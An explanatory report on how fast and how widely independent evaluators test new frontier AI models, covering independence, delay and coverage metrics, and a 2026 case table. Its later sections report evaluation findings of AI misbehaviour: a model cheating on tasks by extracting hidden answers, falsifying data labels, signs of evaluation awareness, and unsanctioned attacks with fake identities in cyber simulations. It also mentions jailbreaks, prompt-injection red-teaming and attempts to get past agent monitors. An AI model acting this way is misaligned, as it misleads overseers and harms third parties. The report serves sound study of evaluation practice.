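# How quickly and how widely outsiders evaluate new frontier AI models

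## What counts as an independent evaluation of a new frontier model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. The cutoff for "near" is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about a year behind the best systems on a broad range of benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models on the same tasks. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models before release and publish much of what they find. In an independent evaluation, a body other than the developer tests the model, reaches its own findings and reports them.

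Independent evaluations are useful because developers have a stake in the results. At a workshop written up by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outsiders also know things the developer's staff don't. Brundage and colleagues point to problems that British and American government testers found in unreleased models and that the developers then fixed.

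A good result from an outside evaluation does not certify that a model is safe. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before February 2025 by what is now the UK AI Security Institute, judges the science too new for that and describes an evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weak points. Little had changed by late September 2026, when Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it was hard to tell at any given time whether the existing tests were enough. He also counted them among the best evidence available.

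### From checkpoint to successor

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved along the way. The developer tests some of them, trains further, adds safeguards and picks a version to release. An outsider who gets access before release may therefore test a slightly different version from the one customers will use.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched in June 2026, is a fairly typical case. Before launch, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) had access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, evidently one without the usual guardrails. The second version matters because when a model refuses a dangerous task, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done it. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers) and answered a questionnaire about risk.

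The public usually doesn't know about this stage while it is happening. METR (2026) limits knowledge of unreleased models' names, the testing dates and even the developer's identity to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. This is reasonable security practice, but it makes the speed of outside testing hard to study, because the date work began is mostly hidden even when the publication date is visible. A test that never leads to a publication may leave no trace.

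The developer then announces the model, normally with a system card, the document in which it reports its tests of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, covers pre-deployment evaluations, including those that the company's policy on severe risks requires. System cards often summarise outside tests as well. The level of detail varies, and NPR found that it can be scant.

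A model can have several release dates, because a developer may open it to a few chosen customers, then to paying users, then to everyone. R&D World reported that OpenAI first gave Sol only to "trusted partners", on 26 June. For outside testers without a special arrangement, the date that matters is when the model becomes available through a public API, the interface that lets other people's software send queries to it. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the parameters for download, so anyone with enough hardware can test the models without asking.

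Outside results can appear at any point from the launch onward. METR published its summary on Sol on 26 June, the day of the limited launch. Evaluators who had no early access start work around then, and the product may have changed by the time they finish. OpenAI issued an updated safety document for the GPT-5.6 family in August. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators who had to discard results because a developer changed the model halfway through a test, and others who suspected that an overloaded provider had swapped in a weaker version without telling them. A result therefore applies only to the version tested and the conditions of the test, even if the product's name stays the same.

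Timing matters because most of the decisions that an outside result could inform come early. In a new model's first weeks, users take it up, businesses decide whether to build on it, and regulators decide whether it needs their attention. A successor may also follow soon. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July 2026, and METR's *Updates* page has a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September, sixty days later and the day that model came out. An evaluator who needed nine weeks for Opus 5 would have published after its successor was released. The result would still have some value, since people go on using old models and nobody can recall open weights, but it would have come too late for many buyers.

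### Who does the testing

The best-known outside testers of dangerous capabilities are small specialist organisations, mostly nonprofits. METR studies what AI agents can do on their own, from small code edits up to AI research. It is known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues aims it hides from the people in charge of it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes one of Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5. Apollo led the model to understand that a high score might cause its developer to block deployment or remove the capability, and then watched for deliberate failure. The model answered correctly, but when Apollo read its reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the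 samples that the model suspected an alignment test. SecureBio tests models for knowledge and skills relevant to biological weapons. These groups typically write a report on one model that includes a good deal of interpretation.

Government institutes do some of the same work with different resources. The UK AI Security Institute began building its team in late 2023 and studies chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous behaviour, effects on society, and whether safeguards hold up under attack. It runs automated question sets, gives models multi-step tasks, and has experts probe them by hand. It also compares people who have AI help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Its particular advantage is national-security expertise, since detailed knowledge of how an attack would work is often secret. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and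 Innovation (CAISI). Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), along with seven other countries and the European Union. The Network started in November 2024 as a network of "safety institutes" and has since changed its name and shifted its focus towards the science of measurement.

Benchmark organisations mostly produce scores. Epoch AI runs models on a range of tests and combines many benchmark results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains abstract puzzles and games that people can solve without specialist knowledge, and verifies models' results on them. Artificial Analysis publishes its own index alongside figures for price and speed. These scores are very useful for comparing models, because each new model is tested on the same tasks as the last one. Readers can learn little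 from them about whether a model would help someone make a weapon or whether its safeguards work.

Academic papers usually start from a research question rather than a product launch. A group may test a dozen models to find out, for example, whether a certain attack works in general. Much of what outsiders know about the weaknesses of benchmarks comes from this work. Brundage and colleagues note that it also scales more easily than privileged testing because it needs no confidential information.

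Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

### How far outside is outside?

An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others, so it helps to ask separately who pays, who grants access, who chooses the tests and who approves publication.

Funding is the simplest test of an evaluator's independence. METR relies on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, and it acknowledged in a disclosure quoted by NPR that this and its work on nonpublic models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also disclosed that some staff on the project in question had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Commercial evaluators can have more tangible ties to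 developers. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access, while another part of Accenture was already promoting Anthropic's tools to businesses.

Developers have the most leverage over evaluators through access. Nobody can test a closed model before release unless the developer agrees, so an evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason not to annoy the company when evaluating the current one. It is hard to know from outside how much this matters in practice. METR's *Featured Research* page lists fifteen model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve are labeled "Partnership". The other three, labeled "No company involvement", all concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish the weights.

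The depth of access matters as well as permission. Brundage and colleagues use "black-box" for access that allows only questions and answers, "gray-box" for a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought, and "white-box" for full access to its weights and internal activations. They found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same black-box access as any customer, and only a few had earlier or deeper access.

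As for the choice of tests, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, sorts outside work into three functions:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own work. The outsider may rerun the developer's tests, review their design, or examine whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.
- Robustness work tests the same safety claims with methods that the outsider selects, including attempts to break the safeguards. The Forum gives METR and Apollo Research as examples.
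- Supplementation lends the developer expertise or extra hands, for instance a biosecurity specialist who designs a test for the company's internal use.

Robustness work best fits the idea of an independent evaluation. However, the Forum would also let a developer's own staff do some of it if they are separate enough from the original team, and that would not ordinarily count as an outside test. Confirmation can involve fully independent judgement without new measurements. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 by assessing the argument in an unredacted copy. Supplementation mostly does not meet the definition, because the findings go to the developer, who decides what to do with them.

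Real engagements mix these. OpenAI asks outsiders who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, arguing that a stripped-down setup understates what a model can do. The argument is technically sound, but the request also gives OpenAI some say in the method. When the AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI supplied the malicious queries and the institute's experts devised the jailbreak, a pattern of prompts that got the model to comply with every query.

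The last control is over publication, and a developer can keep it even when the evaluator writes the report. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it. A summary in a system card is even less independent, because the developer chooses the findings and the wording. Some cards don't name the outside evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues single out Google DeepMind as a company that often mentions external testing without identifying the testers. Readers can learn more when evaluators publish for themselves. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard with a list of questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. Under it, SecureBio disclosed that it had narrowed its evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model for lack of time, which a developer probably wouldn't have volunteered.

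Strictly speaking, a summary in a system card is not an independent evaluation, because the evaluator has not reported anything itself. The summary does show that an outside test took place, and for some models it may be the only sign of one. It makes sense to record these summaries separately from evaluators' own reports.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

"Evaluation" and "audit" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation broadly, as measuring or analysing the properties of AI systems or the organisations that run them, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit, in their sense, combines the two. Outsiders with deep access to confidential information check a developer's safety and security claims and measure its practices against a standard. OpenAI uses "evaluation" more narrowly,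 for one particular test within a broader assessment. The narrower meaning is more convenient for discussing a new model.

The argument for auditing companies is that even an accurate test of a model can give a misleading picture of the risk. A model may pass every test even though its weights are easy to steal, or the company's own staff use a more capable system that it has not released. Evaluating the released product would not reveal either problem. METR has moved some way toward auditing companies. In October 2026 it independently assessed how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. Earlier that year, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

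How much auditing already exists depends on how strictly one defines it. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier auditing as they define it does not yet exist, but they also count METR's 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Many of them work for organisations that do such assessments or want to see more of them, so in describing the need for audits they are partly describing their own line of work. Their distinction between audits and model evaluations is still useful for measuring speed, because an evaluation of a model has a release date to count from, while a review of a company's risk report or monitoring usually doesn't. A company can also receive a thorough review of this kind when no outsider has tested its newest model.

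## How can the speed and coverage of outside evaluation be measured?

Speed can be measured by the evaluation delay, which is the number of days between a model's release and the day an outsider published a result about it. Coverage is the share of models on a chosen list that have an outside result by a stated day. There are several reasonable ways to pick the dates and the list, and the choice can change the measured delay from months to zero.

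### When the clock starts

The developer's announcement is the easiest starting date to find. Developers usually publish their own test results the same day, so measuring from the announcement shows how long the public has only the company's claims about what the model can do. The drawback is that the model may not be available to outsiders yet. If a company announces a model in May and opens it to customers in July, outsiders without a private arrangement will appear two months slower, even though they couldn't have started sooner.

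When a developer stages a release, there is good reason to measure the delay before outside evaluation from the day the first chosen customers get access, because real use and some of the risks begin then. Measuring from general availability is a fairer way to judge most evaluators, but it makes developers who stage their releases look better. If a company restricts a model for three months, those months aren't counted, and a model that never becomes generally available has no start date.

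METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol on the day of the model's limited launch, so the delay is zero days when measured from restricted access and negative when measured from general availability.

For an open-weight model, the natural starting date is the day the developer publishes the weights. If the developer sold API access before then, the day that access began is a better starting date for most purposes.

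Previews make it harder to choose the date from which to measure delay. Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental version in March 2025 and later replaced it with revised previews. Forum user tdko remarked in *tdko's shortform* that METR had "finally" tested the model; METR used the June preview. Whether METR was slow depends on whether that preview counts as a new model, since measuring from March adds more than two months to the delay.

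No starting date suits every question, so a good dataset records all of them and states which one its headline figure uses.

### When the clock stops

The simplest end point is the first score that any outsider publishes. That score is easy to find, but it may be too imprecise to show what the model can do. METR had a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 within about two weeks of the model's release, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model's limit could therefore have been less than one working day's worth of work or more than a full week's.

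A stricter end point is the first report that explains its methods well enough for a reader to judge them. The delay is zero by this standard for Claude Opus 5.5, because METR (2026) published a summary on the model's release day that lists METR's five tasks, gives the length of its API access (10 business days) and discloses that Anthropic had the chance to edit the text before METR approved it. But METR had not added a time horizon for the model to its public log two weeks later, so the delay is at least two weeks if only time horizons count.

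A third option is to wait until several evaluators have published. For model $i$, let $r_i$ be the release date and $e_i^{(k)}$ the date on which the $k$-th independent evaluator publishes its first result. The delay is then

$D_i^{(k)} = e_i^{(k)} - r_i$

With $k = 1$, this is the ordinary evaluation delay. A single group with early access can bring it to zero for every model, even if nobody else evaluates them. Setting $k = 3$ is stricter and gives a better indication of how widely outsiders have tested the model.

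The count should include only organisations that ran tests, which takes some care because results are often copied. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* tabulates values from METR's data file, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a later METR release as news. A search would find all three alongside METR's own page, but only METR ran the tests.

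Whichever end point is used, the delay includes time spent waiting for access, running the tests, and writing up and approving the result. METR says there can be a significant gap between starting a measurement and publishing it. Because the date work began is usually not public, the delay alone can't show who was responsible for it.

### Coverage depends on the list

Coverage is easiest to picture as a table. Each row is a model and each column is an evaluator, or alternatively a type of risk. A cell counts as filled once an independent result exists for that pair. With $N$ models and $M$ columns, coverage by day $t$ is

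$C(t) = \frac{1}{NM}\,\#\{(i,j) : D_{ij} \le t\}$

where $D_{ij}$ is the delay for model $i$ in column $j$ and # means "the number of". Each model runs on its own clock, so $t = 30$ means thirty days after that model's release.

Coverage depends heavily on whether it is measured by model or by each pair of model and risk. Suppose outsiders test ten models for help with cyberattacks within a month but never test any of them for biological risk, scheming or autonomous behaviour. Every model has an outside result, so coverage of models is 100%, but coverage of model-and-risk pairs is only 25%. The second figure is much more useful for finding what outsiders have missed, though it treats all four risks as equally important for every model, which they probably aren't.

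Measuring coverage requires a list of models compiled without looking at which ones the evaluators chose. If the list came from METR's own records, METR's coverage would be 100% by construction. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, METR tells readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models, and says that limited capacity may lead it to skip some releases entirely. In early September 2026, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

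Measures of speed have to include untested models. An evaluator who tests one of ten new models on its release day and ignores the other nine has an average delay of zero if the average covers only tested models. Another evaluator who tests all ten within three weeks looks slower, despite doing more for the public.

### Seven models and one evaluator

METR's page has a dated log of updates, so it is one of the few places where an outsider can work out the delays. This table covers the models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between August 2025 and April 2026. There are seven if one counts OpenAI's "Pro" variants, which use more computing power on each answer, together with the models they belong to. Gemini 3 Pro is a separate model, despite its name. The release dates are from Epoch AI, and the log dates are from METR.

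| Model | Release | Entry in METR's log | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |
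| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | none by 6 October 2026 | at least 166 |

The wait in the last row has grown with each check of the log. As of the 13 August version of METR's page, GPT-5.5 had gone 112 days without a time horizon, and by 2 September it had gone 132 days. Metavert read the data on 6 October and found that the last logged update was still from 8 May, which brings the wait to 166 days.

The median delay for the six models that METR measured is 25.5 days, halfway between 15 and 36. Including GPT-5.5 raises the median to 36 days, the fourth of seven values. GPT-5.5's eventual delay won't change this median, because its delay is already longer than the other six.

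Coverage is 3 of 7 models (43%) by day 30, 5 of 7 (71%) by day 60, and 6 of 7 (86%) by day 90. An advantage of these figures is that they stop changing, because once a model has been out for 30 days, later results don't affect whether it had one by day 30.

The median of measured models alone can make METR appear slower when it publishes more. A first time horizon for GPT-5.5, for example, would raise that median from 25.5 days to 36. METR's next big round of measurements came on 20 November 2026, 211 days after GPT-5.5's release, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A first figure for GPT-5.5 on that date would replace "at least 166" with 211 in the table, but would not change the seven-model median or any of the three coverage figures.

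Seven models are enough to show how the calculation works, but too few to establish a trend. If they are treated as a sample from a longer run of releases, the 95% confidence interval around 3 of 7 is about 10% to 82%. Even that is probably too narrow, because the results are not independent. METR logged Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day. It logged Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on consecutive days, less than a week after it introduced a new version of its method.

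Measured coverage also depends on whether variants count as separate models. METR's log has no entries for OpenAI's "Pro" variants, so counting them separately would lower coverage. Merging them with the standard versions assumes that GPT-5.4's test results are a good enough guide to GPT-5.4 Pro. That is reasonable for most purposes, but generous if the extra computing power makes Pro noticeably more capable.

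Choosing models from the Epoch Capabilities Index tends to make coverage look a little better than it is, because a model can't get a score until someone has run benchmarks on it. A very capable model that no one had benchmarked would be missing from the list. A list of every model above some amount of training compute would avoid this problem, but developers often don't disclose the compute.

### Models that are still waiting

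GPT-5.5 is a censored observation, a term from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. When a trial ends, some patients are still alive, and the researchers know only that they survived at least until then. Similarly, a model with no outside result when the data end has a delay of at least the time from its release to that date.

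Dropping the censored models makes evaluators look faster than they are, and so does treating the waiting time so far as the final delay. For the seven models above, the second method gives a mean of 44 days with the data of 13 August and 52 days with the data of 6 October. The mean rose by about eight days only because more time had passed, and it is still too low because GPT-5.5's true delay is longer than the number entered.

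Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each model for as long as someone has observed it, and then lets it drop out of the calculation. It goes like this:

1. List, in order, each delay at which at least one model got its first result.
2. At each of these delays, count the models that had been out at least that long and had no result just before. Call this number $n$.
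3. Count how many of them got their first result at that delay. Call this $d$. The share that stayed untested is $1 - d/n$.
4. Multiply the shares from all the steps so far.

The product is the estimated share of models still untested after $t$ days:

$S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$

Estimated coverage by day $t$ is $1 - S(t)$, and the median delay is the first day on which $S(t)$ falls to one half or lower. The calculation starts at day zero, so results from before the release are recorded as delays of zero days, unless one measures every model's delay from an earlier date.

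The method is most useful when some models are too new to judge. The next table applies it to the same seven models on 6 October 2026 and on 1 May 2026, when GPT-5.5 had been out for eight days.

| Delay in days | $n$ on 6 October | $d$ | $S$ | $n$ on 1 May | $d$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 0.86 | 7 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 6 | 2 | 0.57 | 5 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 36 | 4 | 1 | 0.43 | 3 | 1 | 0.34 |
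| 55 | 3 | 1 | 0.29 | 2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 77 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On both dates, all seven models start out untested, and GPT-5 gets its result on day 0, which leaves 6/7 untested. The two columns differ from day 15. In the October data, two of the six remaining models get a result that day, so $S$ is 6/7 × 4/6, or 0.57. The May data end before GPT-5.5 reaches day 15, so it has already left the calculation. Two of the five remaining models get a result, and $S$ is 6/7 × 3/5, or 0.51. The median is 36 days on both dates.

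The Kaplan–Meier estimate for October matches plain counting exactly, because GPT-5.5 had by then been out longer than the slowest measured model took to get a result. The methods differ for May. Plain counting on 1 May gives 43% coverage by day 30, but it counts GPT-5.5 as having no result by day 30 when the model had been out for only eight days. Excluding GPT-5.5 gives 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 49%, slightly lower because it includes the eight days GPT-5.5 had gone without a result.

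The bottom right corner of the table shows that the estimate is unreliable when it rests on few models. On the May data, it reaches zero at day 77, which would mean that METR evaluates every record-setting model within eleven weeks. But the estimate at day 77 rested on one model, Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.5 later passed day 77 without a time horizon. It is sensible to print $n$ beside the curve and to ignore the part where $n$ is one or two.

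Kaplan–Meier also assumes that a model drops out of observation for reasons unrelated to how long its test would have taken. This holds when the data end on a certain date, but not when an evaluator has decided to skip a model, because no result is coming and the method still counts the model as awaiting one. If evaluators skip a steady fraction of models, the true curve levels off above zero.

Withdrawn models are a similar case. When METR moved to a new version of its method in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had older estimates, partly because some were no longer publicly available. If a developer withdraws a model before anyone has tested it, treating the withdrawal as ordinary censoring implies that the model might still have been tested later. For coverage, the model should stay in the table with its entry permanently blank.

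### What can go wrong with a dated log

METR's log is unusually good but still needs some cleaning. For example, METR dated its GPT-5 entry 6 August 2025, one day before the model's release, which gives a lag of −1 days. METR had tested GPT-5 before release, and its policy is to publish time horizons once a model is public, so it most plausibly published the result on release day. The table therefore lists the lag as zero.

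GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has two entries, one from 19 November 2025 and one from 3 February 2026. Between those dates, METR changed its method, adopting a larger set of tasks and different software for running them. METR's 29 January post introducing the new method gives only an old-method value for this model, and the February entry evidently adds the new one. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) confirms that METR evaluated the model before its November release. The delay should therefore be measured to the first entry, which makes it zero days. Anyone who used the latest entry for each model would get 76 days. METR also spelled the name with hyphens in the first entry and with spaces in the second, so a script that matches exact names would count two models.

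The logged date for Claude Opus 4.1 is questionable. METR's log lists the model under 6 August 2025, on the same line as GPT-5 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Anthropic had released Opus 4.1 only the day before. METR says that a time horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so a one-day delay would be surprising unless METR had the model early. METR's public announcement of the result also has a different date from the log. METR may have filled in the older entries afterwards, since its page went live in its present form only on 6 February 2026. Where the two dates conflict, the announcement date is better, because the delay is supposed to show how soon the public could learn the result.

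The reconstructed dates have little effect on the seven-model example. Three of its log dates are from before 6 February, and the GPT-5 date has already been corrected. In the worst case for the other two, nobody outside METR could see the results until the page went live. The delay would then rise from 77 to 80 days for Gemini 3 Pro and from 55 to 57 days for GPT-5.2, but the medians and the coverage by days 30 and 60 would stay the same.

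Some results are missing from the log. METR's January post gives time horizons for Claude Opus 4 (86 minutes by the old method) and Claude Sonnet 4 (75 minutes), but the log has no date for either. It also omits the Gemini 2.5 Pro result that tdko mentioned. Anyone using only the log would record all three models as untested, which is worse than getting a date wrong by a few days because it permanently lowers measured coverage. The log also leaves out METR's summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, because it covers time horizons and the summaries are separate reports. The 166 days for GPT-5.5 likewise apply only to time horizons, and METR or other outsiders may have reported on the model in other ways during that period.

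Measuring speed also requires a rule for corrections. METR published its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, 15 days after the model's release, and corrected it on 3 March, 26 days after release, when it fixed a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. The usual practice would be to keep the first date and record the correction separately. Using the date of the latest revision would penalise evaluators who fix their errors, though a first result that later proved badly wrong arguably shouldn't count.

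For a larger dataset, the safest procedure is to find the evaluator's own earliest public statement of each result, save a copy of the page, and record which version of the model the evaluator tested. The log entry for "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" includes the version in the model's name. Comparing developers would need further adjustments, because they differ in what they release and how.

### Delay and the age of models in papers

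Discussions of academic research often mention a different measure, model age at publication. This is the time from the release of the newest model a paper tests to the paper's publication. It can be very different from the evaluation delay, although the two sound similar.

Suppose one group publishes a test of a model 10 days after its release, and another group publishes a new test of the same model 700 days after release. The evaluation delay is 10 days, because it is measured from release to the first published result. If the model is the newest one in both papers, their model ages are 10 and 700 days, with a mean of 355. The second paper raises the mean age but doesn't change how quickly the model was first evaluated. It may be more valuable than the first if people still use the model or if the researchers needed a long record of its behaviour.

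METR's own work has a milder version of this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and METR logged its time horizon 25 days later, on 19 December. Opus 4.5 was also the newest model in the January post on the new method, when it was 66 days old. The same post has new estimates for versions of GPT-4, which first came out in March 2023. Those don't affect the model age, because only the newest model counts, but averaging over every model in the post would make it much higher.

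The two measures differ because delay is measured forward from each model, while model age is measured backward from each paper. A popular older model can be the newest one in hundreds of papers and dominate the average age, but it contributes only one delay. A model that nobody tests doesn't appear in any paper, so it doesn't affect model age, but it is recorded as a censored observation in the delay data and an empty row in the coverage table.

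A low average age therefore isn't evidence of good coverage. If every researcher tested the same famous model in its first week, the papers would have an average model age of a few days, but every other model released that month could have no outside results. A high average age is also compatible with fast first tests, as the example of day 10 and day 700 shows. Model age is a good measure of how current the evidence in a typical new paper is, which matters to policymakers and journalists who rely on the research literature and assume that it describes the models now on sale.

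## How soon after a release do the first outside results appear?

For six prominent models released between April and September 2026, the first outside result appeared within two weeks of release, and on the same day for three of them. Later results were much less regular. A second evaluator sometimes took months to publish, and some evaluators published no report on a model at all.

Four of the models are closed: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The other two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, are Chinese open-weight models. Only selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview.

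Most of the dates below come from the evaluators. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) keep lists of what they publish. Some posts on AISI's list are undated, so the table gives limits for two of them based on the neighbouring posts. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, dates its reports, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also gives the model's release date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* is undated, but Buntz (2026) reported its scores on launch day in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Each delay runs from the day the first customers got access.

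| Model | First release | Evaluator | Subject | First published | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | AISI | Cyberattack skills | by 20 April | at most 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | METR | Time horizon | 8 May | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | CAISI | Benchmarks in five fields | 1 May | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | AISI | Cyberattack skills | 7–21 July | 74–88 |
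| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | METR | | no report by 20 November | at least 210 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | METR | Software tasks | 26 June | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | AISI | Conduct during cyber tests | by 5 August | at most 40 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | UK AISI and CAISI | Cyberattack skills | 23 July | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | METR | | no report by 20 November | at least 127 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | ARC Prize | Unfamiliar games | 3 September | 0 |
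| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | AISI | Conduct in simulated cyber tests | 28 September | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | METR | | no report by 20 November | at least 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | METR | Autonomous capabilities | 22 September | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | AISI | | no post by 25 November | at least 64 |

Six well-known models can show a pattern but not an industry average, because outsiders hurry to test them and probably take longer to test less famous ones.

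The table is also incomplete. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis post scores for many new models, but it is hard to tell afterwards the day a score first appeared. One of them may have published a score for DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3 before the first result listed here. METR's list of reports also omits the broader round of measurements it published on 20 November, which may cover some models without a METR report.

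### Results on launch day

A result published on release day nearly always means that the developer gave the evaluator early access. ARC Prize's scores for Astra were public on 3 September. That day, Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quoted OpenAI's announcement that the model would go first to "a limited set of organizations" and then to paying users over the following days.

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark behind those scores, is a collection of turn-based games without instructions. The model has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal. ARC Prize ran the games with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its task). Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the other harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the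 model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

ARC Prize treats the first figure as the like-for-like comparison between companies. The second better shows what Astra can do with its developer's own tools. Neither is much use for judging risk, and ARC Prize notes that the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed mechanics and definite goals.

Results from some tests more directly related to risk were also public on launch day, but only as summarised by OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers work by AISI, Apollo Research and Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Gray Swan's test used 1,810 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads while it works. An attacker given 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated success rate of 8.5%, compared with 27.0% against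 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Apollo had three days with a near-final version and tested it for strategic deception in six environments. In one of them, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo doesn't think Astra's much lower rate is substantial evidence either way. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, and three days left little time to look for subtler problems.

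AISI's test produced the most worrying result in the card. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the challenge. For example, it wrote harmful code into an unrelated open-source project and created fake identities to deceive the developers. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. Other language models ran the simulation, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be in one. If it attacked only because it had guessed that the targets weren't real, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do in practice. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

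AISI published its own post 25 days later. It had already supplied its main findings for the system card, so the delay wasn't due to waiting for a first result. The post was still useful because it reported that, in the simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems depend on) more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's card contains many comparisons in which Astra behaves better than Sol, but its summary of AISI's work doesn't include this one. A reader who relied on the card during those 25 days would have formed a more favorable view of the trend.

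These tests examined what Astra was inclined to do, while *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* examines what it can do when asked to attack. The report is by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. Astra also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one in a widely used database system. The report is undated, so it is not in the table.

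METR published its launch-day report on GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days before OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. METR had set out to measure Sol's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if it counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust.

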